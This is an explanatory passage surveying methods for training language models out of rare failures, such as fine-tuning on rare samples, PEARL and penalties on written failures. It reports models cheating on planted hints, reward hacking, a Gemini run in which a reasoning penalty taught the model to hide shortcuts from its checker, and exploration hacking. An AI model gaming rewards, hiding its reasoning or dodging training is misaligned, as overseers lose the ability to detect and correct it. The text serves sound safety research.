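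The obvious way to get examples of a rare behaviour is rejection sampling, which draws ordinary responses and keeps those that show the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs at rate ε, this takes an average of 1/ε attempts per example. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether any other method is more efficient. They sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and searched them for seven easily detected behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. From these they made 21 tasks with behaviour rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Each method had to build a sampler that produces the behaviour in at least 10 percent of its responses, and the researchers compared those responses with genuine examples.

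The simplest training method uses rejection sampling to collect examples of the behaviour, then fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. More complex methods learn from the copy's own samples, which should contain more examples as training proceeds. None of the complex methods from earlier work was more efficient than the simplest one. They failed worst on the rarest tasks, where they found few examples to learn from.

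The researchers also tried methods that need no training, using system prompts that ask for the behaviour and steering vectors, which are fixed changes to the model's internal activations. These took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, and fine-tuning caught up after about a million. The table shows one task, swearing when asked what "get sandbagged" means, which the model does about once in 18,000 responses.

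| Sampler | Model runs needed to build it | Coverage error | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on genuine examples | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering vector | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

Both errors are KL divergences. Coverage error is high when the sampler rarely produces the genuine examples, and realism error is high when it produces examples that the original model would hardly ever write. A coverage error of 3.1 means that the sampler produces a typical genuine example about 22 times less often than it should, and an error of 25.1 means about 80 billion times less often. The steering vector reached the benchmark's ceiling of 50, and its published sample response is mostly gibberish.

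Realism matters for training because, as with other off-policy failures, penalizing text that the model would never write can make its real failures more likely. But the realistic sampler takes a lot of compute, and its 3.7 million runs would yield at most about 200 genuine examples. Those examples would come from responses of no more than 50 tokens, whereas an agent's attempt at a task can take dozens of turns.

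More serious behaviours were even harder to elicit. Every method did worse when the researchers let responses run to 2,048 tokens and had a language model judge them. The model directly encouraged suicide in about one in 4,500 responses to the chosen prompt, and explicit instructions to do so never raised the rate to 10 percent.

### A second model that looks for failures

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, built a sampler of this kind into training. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce responses in proportion to

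π(y) exp(−βr(y))

where r is the reward and β controls how strongly the sampler favours bad responses. The factor π(y) keeps it looking for failures that the current policy still finds likely. At each step, the trainer makes an ordinary REINFORCE update on the policy's own responses and also lowers the probability of the failures that the second model found.

RePULSe was first tested on a small model that completed the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

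Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts and tested them on prompts not used in training. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of very bad responses, though it made only half as many updates within the sampling budget. It also seemed to resist GCG attacks better, but that test used only ten prompts.

The same reward model trained the policies and scored the results, so part of the improvement could be specific to that reward model. A more basic limit is that the second model relies on graded rewards, which let a search for offensive text move from mildly rude responses to worse ones. Zhao and colleagues also tried a target that accepted only responses below a threshold. It worked less well, they suspect because it gives no signal until a sample crosses the threshold.

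Deleting the backups is also all or nothing. Xun and colleagues gave every method only a yes or no for each response, because they expect most dangerous behaviours to be like this. Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues had adapted to train their second model, was among the methods that did worse than simple fine-tuning in Xun and colleagues' tests. RePULSe is therefore more promising for behaviours that come in degrees. Zhao and colleagues also note that the second model may have little to learn from if the policy is already well behaved, and that it would be dangerous if stolen.

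### Writing failures, or demonstrating the right response

A trainer can write examples of failures instead of searching for them, or skip the failures and show the model what to do in the risky situation. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on models they had first trained to misbehave.

One group of models learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher said the answer was E. The researchers then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 other questions that contained hints, and tested the models on 200 new ones. The cheating rate is the percentage of questions on which a model answered correctly without the hint but chose the hinted wrong answer with it.

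| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating rate | GPT-OSS-20B: right answers despite hint | Qwen3-4B: cheating rate | Qwen3-4B: right answers despite hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 42.9 |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| Penalty on written cheating | 44.7 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Demonstrations | 5.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 45.6 |
| Cheating followed by a correction | 8.4 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
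| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 |

Penalizing written examples of cheating worked badly. Qwen3-4B almost never followed the hint afterwards, but it almost never answered questions with hints correctly either. The training rewarded normal answers to some questions without hints, but it never showed the model what to do when a hint appeared.

Demonstrations supply that, and they worked well on both models. Each one paired a question and its hint with sound reasoning and the right answer. In another version, the researchers took the beginning of a cheating response, added a correcting sentence and the right solution, and trained the model to imitate only the added part. This did slightly worse than the plain demonstrations, so including the failure brought no benefit here.

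Demonstrations may also account for much of the safety training in commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by example, rather than from reinforcement learning. The paper cautions that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

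Demonstrations are limited because someone has to know the risky situation and the right response to it. He and colleagues could aim their demonstrations at the hints, but a trainer who doesn't know what leads an agent to delete backups can only demonstrate careful behaviour in general.

A milder penalty on written failures can work. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies cases where fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also brings out an unintended one. The researchers collected examples of the unintended behaviour and penalized them with NOPO's loss, which weakens as a response becomes less likely. The unintended behaviour then appeared in 0 percent of responses in every case, while the intended one remained. But this required first discovering the unintended behaviour and describing it well enough to collect examples.

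### A warning label is not a penalty

Written examples of failure can do harm if the model learns from them as ordinary text. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code. In one version, the code was labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The table shows how often the model then wrote insecure code.

| Training text | Insecure code |
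|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with a warning | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Mentions in stories or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warning made almost no difference. The model was trained to predict the next token, so it learned that insecure code follows a warning, and all its outputs after this training included the warning too. Every figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per row. If so, the two kinds of insecure code could differ by two outputs, and the improvement from secure code could also be two outputs.

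This result means that a trainer can't safely add labelled failures to ordinary fine-tuning data and rely on the labels to stop the model from imitating the failures. The result doesn't apply to failures with a negative advantage, since Enkhbayar's training contained no reward or penalty.

### Starting partway through a failure

PEARL, the method in the last row of He and colleagues' table, combines stored failures with on-policy learning. It cuts a stored failure at a random point and has the current model continue from there several times. GRPO then compares the continuations and updates the model only on the text the current model wrote. Other GRPO groups start from the prompt alone, as usual.

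Starting training partway through a task can make a rare outcome common enough to train on. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 tasks, the agent opens the backup folder to look for files to delete, and that it then deletes the backups one time in ten. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. If training starts with the folder already open, the agent deletes the backups in one attempt in ten. Cutting that to one in 1,000 makes the deletion a hundred times rarer overall, even if the agent opens the folder as often as before.

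He and colleagues also tried PEARL on a GPT-OSS-20B model that they had fine-tuned on insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to a bored user. No particular cue triggered these answers, so the corrective training used 500 general safety examples. Training on demonstrations cut the rate to 3.83 percent. A short round of demonstrations followed by GRPO cut it to 3.15 percent, and using PEARL instead of GRPO cut it to 1.02 percent.

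Yet both methods did better without any demonstrations first. GRPO alone reached 0.25 percent and PEARL alone 0.13 percent, or two harmful answers and one in a test of 800 responses. The stored openings seem to matter more for how long the improvement lasts. When the researchers trained the corrected models on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate of harmful answers rose to 14.82 percent for models corrected with demonstrations and 6.28 percent for those corrected with GRPO, but stayed below 2 percent for those corrected with PEARL.

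These models misbehaved often, so the researchers had plenty of failures to store. A trainer whose model fails once in 100,000 attempts would need to get flawed openings elsewhere. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) takes them from another model with weaker safety training. It starts the trained model's reasoning with the other model's unsafe reasoning, then rewards the trained model for reaching a safe answer anyway. On harmless requests it inserts overcautious reasoning instead, so the model can't earn the reward by refusing everything.

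Borrowed openings may lead to situations that the trained model would never reach by itself. *Self-ReSET* (2026) criticises earlier work for neglecting the question of which unsafe states a model should learn to recover from. The best openings would come from the model's own failures, but these are rare and therefore hard to find.

### Changing the model's internal activations

In latent adversarial training, the trainer searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes an unwanted response likely, then trains the model to respond well despite the change. Activations are continuous numbers, so the trainer can search them with gradient descent. This is far easier than searching prompts or waiting for a rare unwanted response.

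The danger is that no real prompt would produce the altered activations. Xun and colleagues saw this problem with steering vectors, a simple related method that they used for sampling instead of training. Steering often produced text that the original model would almost never write, and whether steering failed depended more on the kind of behaviour than on how rare the behaviour was. Steering did better on a 31-billion-parameter model, where it beat a fixed instruction, but the researchers tested only two tasks on that model.

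Enkhbayar did the reverse and removed activations linked to the unwanted behaviour. Setting four internal features to zero while the model was running did not usefully reduce insecure code, which the model still wrote 88 percent of the time. Keeping them at zero during fine-tuning cut the rate to 0 percent but made the model modestly worse at programming. This method needs no sampled failures during fine-tuning, but it does need some examples beforehand, because Enkhbayar found the features by comparing insecure outputs with safe ones.

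### Training on milder, commoner relatives

A trainer can also work on a common mistake in the hope of reducing a rare one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward doesn't target, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w that averages 1, the average level of a trait z changes by

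Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked the changes they measured in models trained with GRPO.

For a behaviour with rate ε, the equation becomes Δε = ε(w_B − 1), where w_B is the average factor for responses that show the behaviour. Suppose the agent deletes files without asking in 2 percent of its attempts, and one in 2,000 of those attempts deletes the backups. The overall rate of backup deletion is again 1 in 100,000. A training step with 8,192 responses contains about 164 unapproved deletions, and usually none of them includes the backups. If training halves the probability of every unapproved deletion, it also halves the rate of backup deletion.

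But the agent might learn to ask before it deletes temporary files and keep treating backups as before. Then w_B stays at 1 and the rate of dangerous behaviour doesn't change. The trainer can't easily tell which has happened, because measuring w_B requires examples of the rare behaviour.

Experiments by He and colleagues show that such links between behaviours can be strong in one case and weak in another. Training on insecure code produced harmful advice about unrelated matters, and 500 general safety examples removed most of it. But the model that PEARL had corrected in this way still followed planted hints on 25.6 percent of questions, not much less than the original model's 32.6 percent.

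Some testers treat mild misbehaviour as a warning sign. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging if cheating and more dangerous behaviour have a common cause, but it would be misleading if training had removed only the kinds of cheating that the tests look for.

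### What the checker can't see

All the methods that penalize failures depend on a checker to recognise them. A penalty can reach the evidence of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

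During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew as much as the signs of them did, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

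In a similar run where the checker couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training with a checker that reads the agent's reasoning for plans to delete backups could likewise teach the agent to stop writing those plans down. A checker that inspects the disk after each attempt would instead penalize the deletion itself, whatever the agent writes. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) raises the further possibility that a model could deliberately avoid showing a behaviour during training, so that training cannot change it.

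A checker can also miss behaviours that didn't exist when someone designed it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives examples from training on a reward model with no added penalties. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In clinical counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. A list of penalties written before training would probably have included neither. The paper's method therefore searches for new patterns throughout training and penalises them.

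### Can penalized text come back?

A penalty might also teach a model something it didn't know. Suppose an agent finds and exploits an obscure flaw in a company's software, and the trainer penalises that attempt. To avoid the exploit reliably, the model may have to memorise it. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later use such knowledge.

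Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 2,560 random passwords of 16 tokens each. He used DPO to teach it to avoid all of them after the word "regular", then taught it to produce 95 percent of them after the word "reverse". The model had seen the other 5 percent only as rejected examples, but after "reverse" it still gave them a likelihood about 13 percent above chance.

The effect was small but consistent over eight runs. It was negligible in practice, since a random guess at a whole password is right about once in 4 × 10²² tries. Roger also had to freeze half the network to produce it, it appeared only in some models, and it disappeared when passwords the model had seen only as rejected examples made up more than a quarter of the total. He measured the effect at its peak, which did not last. The experiment therefore shows that penalized text can come back, but not that it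 is likely to. Roger advises laboratories to limit sensitive information in penalized examples unless they can show that the effect is very unlikely in their models.

He and colleagues studied a more ordinary kind of return, in which further training revives a behaviour the model already knew. They corrected models that cheated, then trained them on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate roughly doubled whichever correction method they had used: from 5.9 to 11.1 percent with demonstrations, 6.6 to 12.4 with GRPO, and 2.0 to 4.1 with PEARL. Qwen3-4B's rate rose less after correction with demonstrations, from 3.9 to 4.5 percent. The harmful advice that came from training on insecure code hardly returned.

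Training on 2,000 new examples of cheating brought back much more cheating. GPT-OSS-20B then cheated on 35.5 percent of questions after learning from demonstrations, 36.3 percent after GRPO, and 21.8 percent after PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, the effect of demonstrations lasted better than that of PEARL. A rate measured right after corrective training can therefore underestimate how often a model will misbehave if its developer, or anyone else with access to its parameters, trains it further.
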